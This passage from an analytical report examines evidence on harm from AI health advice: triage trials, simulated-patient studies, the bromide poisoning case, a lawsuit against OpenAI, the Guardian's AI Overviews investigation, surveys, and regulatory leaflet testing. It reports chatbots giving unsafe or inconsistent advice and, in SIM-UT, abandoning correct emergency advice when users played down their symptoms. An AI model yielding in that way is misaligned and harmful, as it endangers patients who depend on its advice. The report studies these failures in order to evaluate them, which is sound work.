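|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, but their choices of care did not differ significantly. With 600 responses per group, comparisons between one chatbot's users and the control group have a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way, so the trial cannot rule out a small benefit or harm. All four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

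The fall from 94.9 to under 34.5 per cent is a poor measure of harm. The control group named relevant conditions more often but chose no better care, so people evidently don't need the right diagnosis to go to the right place. The scoring may also have favoured the models, because a longer list of conditions is more likely to include a relevant one, and participants listed only 1.33 on average.

The dispositions are a fairer comparison, since everyone had to pick one. Participants chose wrongly about 57 per cent of the time, and the models, given the full scenario, 43.7 per cent, a gap of about 13 points. Even if every participant had ended up with the model's answer, about 44 in 100 choices would still have been wrong.

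### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for conditions that the chatbot had mentioned, which shows roughly where the relevant ones disappeared.

| Stage | Included a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbot's side of a conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% |

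About 26 points disappeared before the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, and at least 34 afterwards.

Part of the first loss came from users leaving out information. The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message included only some of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, and the other nine never did. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest. When tested alone, the models had an easier task because the researchers asked them directly to name the relevant conditions.

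The chatbots also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. Another recommended an incomplete US phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation, although the participants lived in the UK.

In the most extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Neither could have known that a slightly different message would bring the opposite advice, and an auditor who tested only one of the wordings would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

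The second loss occurred when users chose which of the chatbots' suggestions to keep. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7 per cent were correct, so people did little better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant justified a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others steered the conversation away from a chatbot's mistake.

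These figures cover only the names of conditions. Bean and colleagues do not report how often the chatbots recommended the right level of care during the conversations, so we cannot tell how many wrong choices followed good advice and how many followed bad. The conversations are public, so other researchers could count these recommendations.

### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict the results

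Developers often test models' medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 of these questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually reached the 60 per cent needed to pass, but their scores on an illness were largely unrelated to how well people using the same model did on that illness. In several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the exam questions while its users scored below 20 per cent.

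An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers. It does not test whether a model can get those facts from someone who doesn't know which symptoms matter, or whether that person understands the reply. The comparison is rough for some illnesses, though. Only six questions covered tinnitus, so one more right answer would raise that score by about 17 percentage points.

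Simulated patients did much better than the human participants, even though holding a conversation seems to make them a more realistic test. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it each scenario, and let it consult the same three chatbots in 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time.

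The simulated patients were also poor at showing which scenarios people would find hard. On scenarios where simulated patients did ten points better, people did only about two to three points better for dispositions, and for conditions there was no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model. The simulated patients also behaved far too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, their ten attempts at the disposition were either all right or all wrong.

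Research outside medicine suggests why chatbots do better with simulated users than with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that AI systems succeeded at customer-service tasks 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated users, who volunteered all the relevant information at the start and tolerated mistakes. The simulated users in *Lost in Simulation* (2026) asked questions in 18.8 per cent of their turns, compared with 9.8 per cent for people. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that users may leave out context without meaning to, unlike the simulated users in the first study.

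Simulations are still useful for finding faults. In *SIM-UT* (2026), triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and the medical model MedGemma first recognised emergencies such as bleeding in pregnancy, then backed down when the simulated user played down the symptoms without adding new facts. A simulation cannot measure how often real patients play down their symptoms, so it cannot show how often they would trigger this fault.

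### When people read advice without a conversation

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Germany that gave 600 people descriptions real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then chose again after reading advice from either ChatGPT or the symptom-checking app Ada. The researchers had obtained the advice beforehand by entering the full descriptions, so participants could not leave out symptoms. This makes the task closer to reading a summary than to using a chatbot.

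| Right choices | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Emergencies | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| Cases for a doctor | 83.8% | 85.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-care cases | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |

The flat overall result for ChatGPT may come from two opposite effects. ChatGPT made people significantly worse at recognising when they could stay at home, but it may have helped them recognise emergencies. So few participants had an emergency case that a rise of 23 points was not statistically significant.

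Most participants (249 of 299) chose the same level of urgency after reading ChatGPT's advice as before, while 39 chose a higher level and 11 a lower one. In separate interviews, some people said that contradictory or overwhelming information made them want to see a doctor quickly. One had been fairly sure that the symptoms weren't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first.

Ada's result shows that advice can improve lay decisions. The app had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70 per cent), so people who read its advice closed about two thirds of the gap between their unaided accuracy and the app's. But the researchers picked one of the best-performing apps and entered the symptoms themselves. People who answer the app's questions at home may get worse advice.

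### A correct summary and a wrong decision

Leaving out a symptom can cause an error when someone types a question into a search engine, but not when they read a summary of a supplied document. Both readers still have to find the advice that applies to them. In the UK trial, at least half of the people whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition seem not to have named one in their final answer.

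The order of a text can cause this problem even when every sentence is true. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, told ChatGPT in July 2026 that a patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning. The reply began with sips of fluid, bland food and rest. Further down, it advised urgent care for anyone with a significant underlying condition. A person with diabetes who has skipped an insulin injection needs that later advice, because vomiting can be a sign of ketoacidosis. An auditor could approve every sentence, yet this reader could stop at the food advice and miss the advice to seek urgent care. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, counts it as a separate fault when an answer has relevant medical content but does not make the next action easy to identify.

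Harm could remain even if every summary were correct. In an invented example, 100 people each read one summary, and 90 of the summaries are correct. If 70 per cent of people who read a correct summary choose the right care, and 20 per cent of those who read a faulty one do, then 35 people fail to choose the right care. Correcting every summary would reduce that number to 30.

> Wrong choices after correct summaries = 90 × 30% = 27
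>
> Wrong choices after faulty summaries = 10 × 80% = 8
>
> Wrong choices if all 100 were correct = 100 × 30% = 30

Correcting every summary would reduce the wrong choices from 35 to 30. Some of the remaining 30 are baseline errors, made by people who would have chosen badly whatever they read.

### Whether newer models would do better

The trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were old by 2026. One of the trial's authors, a GP, responds to this objection in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* by citing studies in which newer models had the same problems with triage. Those studies answer it only partly, because triage tests without human users cannot show how well people do with a newer model. The models' own advice has probably improved since 2024, which should prevent some wrong choices. Less may also be lost in the conversation between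 user and chatbot, but this needs testing with people.

In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic open the conversation. Each model received four vague complaints, such as a sore leg that later turned out to suggest a blood clot. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and complaint, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to zero. Even without the instruction, the models corrected a patient's unsafe plan, such as going to sleep, in eight of nine cases. The test used only four complaints and no human participants, so it demonstrates the problem but can't provide an error rate. It does suggest that developers can fix part of the first loss with little effort.

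Several trials have found benefits, though for other people or other tasks:

- In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5 per cent of students with a language model chose the correct main diagnosis, compared with 32.4 per cent without one. Medical students know far more than most patients about which findings matter.
- Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, had 97 Australians look for health services and subsidies with Microsoft Copilot or Google. Copilot users did better on two of eight tasks, with no clear difference on the others, and average accuracy was 68.2 and 65.9 per cent. Copilot users wrote longer answers, which may have helped because the markers did not deduct points for wrong information.
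- *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), offered to 5,960 US adults, compared a basic chatbot with two that guided people through preparing for an appointment. Users of the guided versions more often felt prepared, but feeling prepared is a rating and not a choice of care.

A trial in China is closer to a replication. According to a registration reproduced by Syfrah (2025), it aimed to recruit 6,360 adults, each judging one of 48 scenarios before and after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. With groups of equal size, it could reliably detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points in correct triage. The UK trial could reliably detect a difference of about eight points between one chatbot and the control group. The Chinese trial finished in July 2025, but the registration gives no results.

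Better models can also help only to a limited extent. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies and found that lay people chose the right level of care 47.3 to 62.4 per cent of the time unaided, while language models alone did so 57.8 to 76.0 per cent of the time. Even if everyone followed the advice of the most accurate of those models, about a quarter of people would still choose the wrong level of care.

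### Imagined symptoms and a free choice of sources

Participants in the UK trial were not ill, and the direction of the resulting bias is unclear. The scenario gave them an organised list of symptoms to copy, which a person in pain does not have. But a real patient can answer follow-up questions that the scenario doesn't cover, and has a stronger reason to read the chatbot's reply carefully than a participant paid £2.25. Fear could make patients more cautious, or lead them to play down their symptoms.

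The evidence from real patients is more limited. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop a conversation on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. With 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3 per cent, and the study had no comparison group. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, describes research by Cotte and colleagues on what patients intended to do and what care they sought after using an AI symptom checker. The research found more appropriate use of care, but a symptom checker may work differently from an open-ended chatbot.

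A weaker objection is that the control group could search the web. People with symptoms already do this, so it is the right baseline for testing whether a chatbot improves on their usual behavior. The comparison cannot show whether a chatbot is better than no help, which matters for people who would otherwise guess. Letting the control group search also makes the trial harder to repeat, because AI Overviews now appear for most health questions. Researchers would need to record which control participants read one, or they could end up comparing one AI answer with another.

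## Case reports, press investigations and surveys

People in the care-seeking trials were judging hypothetical illnesses, so a wrong choice could not injure them. Evidence of harm has to come from people who used AI for their own health, and there is little of it. The best-known examples are a poisoning that doctors described in a medical journal, a lawsuit against OpenAI, and a newspaper investigation of AI Overviews. Pollsters have also asked people what they did after consulting a chatbot.

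### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who went to an emergency department because he believed that his neighbour was poisoning him. At first he did not mention taking any medicines or supplements. A blood test appeared to show too much chloride, and within a day he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. After he tried to escape, the hospital held him involuntarily and treated him with an antipsychotic drug.

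The chloride reading was false, because the laboratory's test registers large amounts of bromide as chloride. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. Bromide was a common ingredient of sedatives in the early 20th century, and too much of it causes bromism, a form of poisoning that can bring on psychosis, acne and poor coordination.

When the man had improved, he explained that he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for his health, but could only find advice about eating less sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out the chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He spent three weeks in hospital, and two weeks after leaving he was still well without the antipsychotic.

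Nobody knows exactly what he asked or what ChatGPT answered. The doctors had no access to the conversation, and they could not recreate it because the chatbot's answers vary and depend on earlier messages. Judging by the dates, he had used either ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When the doctors asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Their test shows that this version could suggest bromide, but not that it did so for him. Both versions are now several generations old.

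The man remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, though his doctors thought this probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. ChatGPT may have left out that restriction, which would be a lost condition, or included it without warning against eating bromide, which would be an omission. The man may also have misread an adequate answer.

Eichenberger and colleagues report only that the man had read about the swap in ChatGPT, but later accounts are often more definite. A New York Post headline blamed "dangerous ChatGPT advice". Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticises the headline as sensational, although the magazine's own summary has the man "following AI advice". DeVerna and colleagues also write that he followed the chatbot's advice. These retellings by people therefore also overstate certainty. According to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, OpenAI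 responded in 2025 that it was working to reduce such risks and training its products to encourage people to seek professional advice.

### Whether ChatGPT caused the poisoning

Drug safety specialists face a similar problem when a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. Many of them use the Naranjo scale, published in 1981, which scores the answers to ten questions. A total of 9 or more classifies the drug as a definite cause, 5 to 8 as a probable one, 1 to 4 as a possible one, and 0 or less as a doubtful one.

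The middle column of the table uses the scale as intended, to assess whether bromide made the man ill. The right-hand column uses it to assess whether ChatGPT led him to take bromide, treating the conversation as the drug and his decision as the reaction. Nobody has validated the scale for chatbot advice, so the scores in that column are only an illustration.

| Question | Bromide and the illness | ChatGPT and the decision |
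|---|---|---|
| Have earlier reports established this effect? | Yes: +1 | No: 0 |
| Did the effect come after the exposure? | Yes: +2 | Yes, by his account: +2 |
| Did it improve when the exposure stopped? | Yes: +1 | Unknown: 0 |
| Could something else have caused it? | Yes, vitamin B12 deficiency: −1 | Yes, his own research: −1 |
| Did a test detect a harmful amount? | Yes, in his blood: +1 | No, the conversation is missing: 0 |
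| Does objective evidence confirm the effect? | Yes: +1 | Yes, his blood shows that he took it: +1 |
| Total | 5 (probable) | 2 (possible) |

The other four questions score 0 in both columns because there is no evidence on them. One is whether the reaction returned when the patient took the drug again, which no doctor could ethically test here.

Bromide would score 8 instead of 5 if the doctors had ruled out other causes of the psychosis. The man had a vitamin B12 deficiency, which can cause psychosis, but such a high bromide level makes the deficiency a much less likely explanation.

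If the conversation were recovered and contained the suggestion, ChatGPT's score would rise by one point, and the chatbot would remain a possible cause. Evidence that the man would not have found bromide any other way would add three points and make ChatGPT a probable cause. The score therefore depends most on what he would have done without the chatbot. He wanted to give up chloride anyway, and an ordinary web search might have led him to bromide. But in his own reading he had found only advice about sodium, so ChatGPT may well have given him the idea.

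The World Health Organization's drug monitoring centre in Uppsala uses descriptive categories instead of points. One is for reports that have too little information to assess and no way to get more. Without the conversation, some assessors might put the link to ChatGPT in that category.

### A lawsuit over a blood clot

In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco court. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for symptoms that came before a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The New York Times and CBS News (*ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026) covered the case.

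The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that the plaintiff accuses the company of negligence and of practising medicine without authorisation. He wants damages and a halt to ChatGPT Health until independent auditors consider it safe. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that the company does not intend it to replace medical professionals.

If the allegation is true, the chatbot's error was changed urgency. That alone would not prove that the chatbot caused the emergency, because Winters might have waited anyway, or the clot might have become dangerous even with earlier treatment. OpenAI's reply is about how people should use the product and does not settle what happened to Winters. The lawsuit could eventually provide better evidence than the bromide case, because lawyers can ask a court to order a company to hand over its records.

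In a later lawsuit, a man alleges that ChatGPT's advice about treating his mental health problems led to a crisis, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).

### The Guardian's investigation of AI Overviews

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that it had searched Google for health topics and shown the AI Overviews to charities and medical experts, several of whom found misleading or incorrect advice. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* describes two of the main examples, and a third concerned liver tests. Each could have resulted from the summary leaving out a qualifying condition. In two of the three, the experts criticised the advice more strongly than other reputable health advice supports.

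One Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and warned that a patient who followed it might become too unwell for treatment. On its page *What diet should I eat with pancreatic cancer?* (Pancreatic Cancer UK, 2026), the charity tells patients that having the cancer does not mean they need to avoid any food. It advises those who have lost weight to cook with high-fat ingredients and avoid low-fat products. Patients may need extra enzyme capsules to digest a fatty meal, because the cancer can stop the pancreas from making enough enzymes.

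American sources are more cautious about fat. UCLA Health's *People diagnosed with pancreatic cancer face added challenge* lists high-fat meats and cheeses among the foods to avoid. The American Institute for Cancer Research says some patients need to avoid excess fat because they lack enzymes. PanCAN's *Diet and Nutrition*, a booklet from a patient charity, recommends lean meat and low-fat dairy, but also avocados, olives and nuts for their calories. It limits added oils only for patients at a healthy weight.

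If the Overview used a page like AICR's, it turned advice for some patients into advice for all, but if it used a list like UCLA Health's, it may have been faithful to its source. Either way, a patient who was losing weight could have followed the advice and lost more.

Another Overview listed the Pap test, used in cervical screening, as a test for vaginal cancer. Athena Lamnisos, chief executive of the cancer charity Eve Appeal, called this "completely wrong information". Yet the US National Cancer Institute's *Vaginal Cancer Treatment (PDQ®)* lists the Pap test among the tests doctors may use to diagnose vaginal cancer. The Canadian Cancer Society's *Finding vaginal cancer early* explains that the test may find vaginal cancer but is not a regular screening test for it, because its purpose is to find abnormal cervical cells. The Overview's statement could therefore be faithful to a good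 source, but without this limitation it could still endanger a woman whose Pap test was clear, because she might feel reassured and ignore abnormal bleeding.

The third example involved the normal ranges for liver blood tests. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, the Overview did not account for the reader's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. This is a lost condition if the Overview presented ranges for some people as if they applied to everyone. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) describes how someone with liver disease might decide that their results are normal and delay follow-up care. Many laboratories print their own range beside each result, so some readers would have had better information at hand.

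Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind also criticised Overviews about psychosis and eating disorders and warned that some could lead people to avoid seeking help.

### Google's reply and what it removed

Google told the Guardian that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots" but that, as far as it could tell, they linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice. It later told Gizmodo that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many cases the information was not inaccurate. Reputable organisations publish statements similar to the advice on fat and the Pap test, which gives Google's reply some support but does not make the Overviews safe for every reader.

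Google also said that Overviews are about as accurate as featured snippets. Featured snippets are a relevant baseline, but Overviews could still cause more harm at the same error rate if readers trust an AI answer more or are less likely to open the links below it.

Google removed the Overviews for two searches, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and "liver function tests". Gizmodo found that these searches then returned short excerpts from ordinary results. Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* cites Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, who found that a similar search, "lft reference range", still produced an AI summary. Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of "Dangerous" Medical Information* reports that Google declined to comment on individual removals, so taking down an Overview does not amount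 to admitting that it was wrong.

None of these news reports identifies a reader who was injured. The experts were judging potential harm, as clinicians do when they rate chatbot answers. However, the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents records the harm as having happened. Its AI-written entry, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation*, lists injury and death among the types of harm, although its explanation relies on experts' warnings about what could happen and names no victim. The OECD does not present such entries as its official view, but a researcher who used them to count actual harm would include deaths that nobody had reported.

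The investigation cannot be used to estimate an error rate, because journalists chose the searches and reported the striking results. Repeating a search would not settle the disagreement about screenshots, because the Guardian found that the same search could produce different summaries at different times.

### What people tell pollsters

Surveys can reach people whose experiences never appear in a journal or a newspaper. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, found in *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) that 32 per cent of adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. The poll surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 (SSRS, *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*, 2026). In June, KFF (2026) reported that 29 per cent of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from about 17 per cent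 two years earlier.

Gallup and the non-profit West Health surveyed more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports on a survey from June 2026. Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* reports the results of a fourth survey, of about 1,000 people, from the insurance marketplace eHealth. The figures for KFF's follow-up question come from Medical Economics (2026).

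| Survey | Adults who used AI for health | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| KFF | 32% | 42% of those who asked about physical health did not follow up with a clinician |
| Gallup | 25% | About 14 million adults skipped a visit |
| Pew | 34% | 15% of all adults use chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor |
| eHealth | 50% | Almost two thirds of users acted on the advice without consulting a doctor |

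In KFF's survey, about 29 per cent of adults had asked a chatbot about their physical health, and 42 per cent of those, or about 12 per cent of all adults, did not follow up with a clinician. The 42 per cent figure does not measure missed care, because some of these people had probably asked about a cold or a healthy diet and did not need a clinician, while others might not have seen one even without a chatbot. Among people who asked about mental health, 58 per cent did not follow up. Younger adults were about twice as likely as older ones not to follow up.

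Cost also makes the figure harder to interpret. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32 per cent gave affordability as a major reason for turning to AI. If they could not have paid for an appointment, the right comparison is between using a chatbot and getting no professional advice.

Gallup's question is closer to measuring an effect, because it is about visits that people skipped after using AI, but the size of the effect is uncertain. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* reports that 14 per cent of the people polled had skipped a visit, which it equates to 14 million adults. West Health (2026) reports that a quarter of adults, or over 66 million, use AI for health. That implies about 264 million adults in total, of whom 14 million would be about 5 per cent.

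> 14% of all adults = 0.14 × 264 million = 37 million
>
> 14% of AI users = 0.14 × 66 million = 9 million

Neither calculation gives 14 million, so the percentage probably refers to a different group from the one FOX 29 describes. If 14 million is right, it is about 5 per cent of all adults, or 21 per cent of those who use AI for health.

A skipped visit may also be harmless. FOX 29 reported that 19 per cent of people felt they had been able to skip a medical test, while 22 per cent believed AI had helped them identify a concern sooner. We cannot subtract the benefits from the harms, because some tests may have been unnecessary and some concerns may have been false alarms. We would need people's later medical records to tell which visits mattered.

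The eHealth result is weaker evidence about the general public. It comes from a commercial survey in which half of the respondents had used AI for medical advice, far more than in the other surveys. The survey also found that 29 per cent had complete faith in AI's answers, whereas Gallup found that only 4 per cent of users strongly trusted their accuracy. Different wording may explain part of this gap, but its size suggests that the eHealth respondents were unusually enthusiastic about AI.

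None of the figures in these surveys counts injuries, and adding a question about them would not help much if injuries are rare. Suppose AI advice injures one user in 1,000 each year. Gallup's sample contained roughly 1,375 users, so we would expect one or two injuries among them. If one user in 200 ticked the wrong box or misunderstood the question, about seven people would report injuries that never happened, several times the real number. Surveys also miss people who died and people who never connected the harm they suffered with a chatbot.

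### Watching people search

Surveys depend on memory, and people may not remember an AI Overview they glanced at for a few seconds last month. Researchers can avoid this problem by watching people search. DeVerna and colleagues cite an interview study by Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) on how people look for health information with Google's AI Overviews, ChatGPT and the voice assistant Alexa. It used a think-aloud protocol, in which participants describe their thoughts during a task.

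This method is useful for studying the early steps between an error and an injury. An interviewer can see whether someone stops reading after the first sentence, opens a link, or notices that an answer came from AI. If a participant reads out the usual paracetamol limit and scrolls past the advice about body weight, the interviewer can ask why.

Talking aloud can also change how people read. Someone explaining each choice to an interviewer may check more sources than they would alone at night with a sick child. The interviewer also does not see what the person does days later, so researchers can use a think-aloud study to explain how a mistake might begin, but not to establish whether it injures anyone.

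### Why harm from AI advice may go unrecorded

DeVerna and colleagues argue that the lack of known cases is part of the problem. A chatbot's answer normally leaves no record outside the company that runs it, and researchers have no routine way to study these conversations. By contrast, when a doctor gives bad advice, the visit is recorded in the patient's chart. A harmful drug can generate an adverse-event report, and regulators can see a misleading advertisement.

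Readers are also unlikely to complain, because a wrong answer can sound as fluent and confident as a right one. Harm to people with little access to healthcare may be especially hard to count, since they are less likely to return to a doctor who could discover the mistake. Someone who reads a health claim on social media may not know that AI wrote it.

The argument is strongest for AI Overviews, because a person who recalls alarming advice a week later may search again and see a different summary, as the Guardian's journalists did. It is weaker for chatbots that save conversations, because a patient can reopen the chat or show the doctor a screenshot. Treated injuries also usually leave some record. The bromide patient's chart documented his poisoning in detail and lacked only the evidence connecting it to ChatGPT.

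Benefits also go unrecorded. If a chatbot persuades someone with an early stroke to go to hospital, the chart will record the stroke but may not mention the chatbot. Because records are missing, known cases are a poor guide to the amount of harm, but this does not show that the unrecorded harm is large or that it exceeds the unrecorded benefit.

We cannot divide the number of published cases by the number of users to get an injury rate, because doctors do not record every injury and its cause. Gizmodo reports OpenAI's estimate that more than 40 million people send ChatGPT a health question every day, but one documented poisoning among so many users does not show that injuries are rare.

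DeVerna and colleagues propose giving people a right to obtain their own health conversations and creating a system that collects reports of harm, as drug regulators do. A single report might be no more conclusive than the bromide case, but many similar reports could reveal a pattern that no individual doctor would notice. They also want AI companies to disclose the concerning exchanges they flag internally. Companies have an incentive to underreport, so the proposal includes access for independent researchers. Because health conversations are sensitive, any such system would need strict rules about who can read them.

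Even a good reporting system would probably pick up unusual injuries more often than ordinary ones. Bromide poisoning is rare and a blood test can confirm it, so the doctors had good reason to find out what the man had been eating. Someone who waits two extra days with chest pain after a chatbot reassures them looks like any other patient who came in late. The chatbot's advice will be missing from the chart unless a doctor asks about it and writes down the answer.

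## Tests that regulators set for patient information

Medicines regulators try to catch unclear wording before a product goes on sale by having manufacturers test written information on members of the public. Case reports, by contrast, identify bad advice only after someone has followed it. The regulators' official methods include sample questions, pass marks and rules about who to recruit, so researchers could adapt them for AI summaries.

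### Finding and understanding a point in a leaflet

EU law requires the leaflet in a medicine's packet to reflect consultations with the patients who will use it. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) explains how companies can meet this requirement through user testing, though they may use another method if they justify it. The guideline is still in use. Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, refers companies to it in its *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026).

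An interviewer meets one participant at a time, for up to 45 minutes, and usually asks 12 to 15 questions about the leaflet. Participants must find the right passage, explain it in their own words and describe what they would do. The questions avoid the leaflet's wording and order, so participants can't answer just by matching words. The company recruits people who might need the medicine, excludes doctors, nurses and pharmacists, and tries to include people who find written information difficult. After a small pilot, it tests the leaflet on ten people, revises it if necessary, and continues with new participants until 20 people have tested the final version.

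To pass, 90 per cent of participants must find the information, and 90 per cent of those must understand it:

> 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

For 20 people that is 16.2, which the Commission rounds to 16. At least 16 people have to answer each question correctly, so a company cannot use an easy question to make up for a hard one. But the 16 people can differ from one question to the next. If four people answer each of 15 questions wrong, there are 60 wrong answers in total, so a leaflet can pass even if every reader gets three questions wrong.

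Twenty people are also too few to measure how well the public would do. The Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for a share p among n people, with z equal to 1.96:

> Limits = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)
>
> Limits = (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192 = 0.58 and 0.92

A result of 16 out of 20 is therefore compatible with a true rate between about 58 and 92 per cent. The next table shows how often a question would pass at different true rates.

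| Share of the public who would answer correctly | Chance that at least 16 of 20 do |
|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 81% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% |

A warning that three in ten people would get wrong has about a one in four chance of passing. If the company tested the same wording on two separate groups, the chance that it would pass at least once would be 42 per cent. Good leaflets can also fail, because every question has to pass. If 90 per cent of the public would answer each of 15 questions correctly, and answers to different questions were unrelated, the leaflet would pass all 15 only about half the time. People who get one question wrong probably get others wrong too, which makes a full pass more likely.

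The small groups make more sense as a way to find faults, which is how the European Commission describes user testing. If a sentence confuses 30 per cent of readers, there is a 97 per cent chance that it will confuse at least one of the first ten, and the interviewer can see where. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the finished leaflet is safe.

The company also chooses the questions. The guideline forbids trivial questions and advises companies not to avoid serious safety issues, but the regulator has to notice if a company avoids them. Because the interviewer asks people to search the leaflet, the test cannot measure how many would open it at home.

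### Targets fixed before the study starts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires a larger study for nonprescription medicines. People who buy these medicines may never speak to a doctor, so they depend on the label. FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010) explains how to run such a study, but its recommendations are not legally binding.

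The company first identifies the messages with the most serious consequences for consumers, such as the dose or a warning about who should not take the drug. Before the study begins, it sets a target for each message according to how much a misunderstanding would matter medically. The label passes only if the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of right answers is above the target. For example, 16 right answers out of 20 would not meet a target of 60 per cent.

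Questions should test whether people can apply the label. One sample question asks how many teaspoons a mother should give her eight-year-old son, who weighs 52 pounds. Another asks whether a pregnant woman can take the drug. Half of those who guess "okay" or "not okay" would be right by luck, so the interviewer also asks an open question to check the answer.

The FDA wants the share of participants with low literacy to match the share in the US population, with enough of them to analyse separately. Researchers should identify these people with a reading test, because education level is not a reliable substitute. One suitable test is REALM, developed by a team led by Terry Davis, who also led the prescription label study. If the label requires people to work out a dose by weight or age, a test that covers numbers may be better.

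These studies have no comparison group, so they can show that enough people understand a label, but not that people understand it better than another version. An AI summary could therefore pass even if it was worse than the leaflet it replaced. According to the guidance, the results also "do not predict consumer behavior". To learn how people use a medicine, companies run a separate actual use study.

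### Whether people know that a medicine is unsuitable for them

Someone may understand that a drug is unsafe for people with a certain condition but not realise that they have the condition themselves. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) covers how to test whether people can apply a label to themselves. Participants read the label, think about their own health and decide whether the drug is right for them. If the drug is most dangerous to a particular group, such as people with diabetes, the company can recruit extra people from that group.

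The result depends heavily on whose decisions the company counts. In an invented example, 400 people read about a painkiller that is unsafe for anyone who has had a stomach ulcer, and 40 of them have had one.

| Decision | Can take it | Should not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Would take it | 342 | 30 |
| Would not take it | 18 | 10 |

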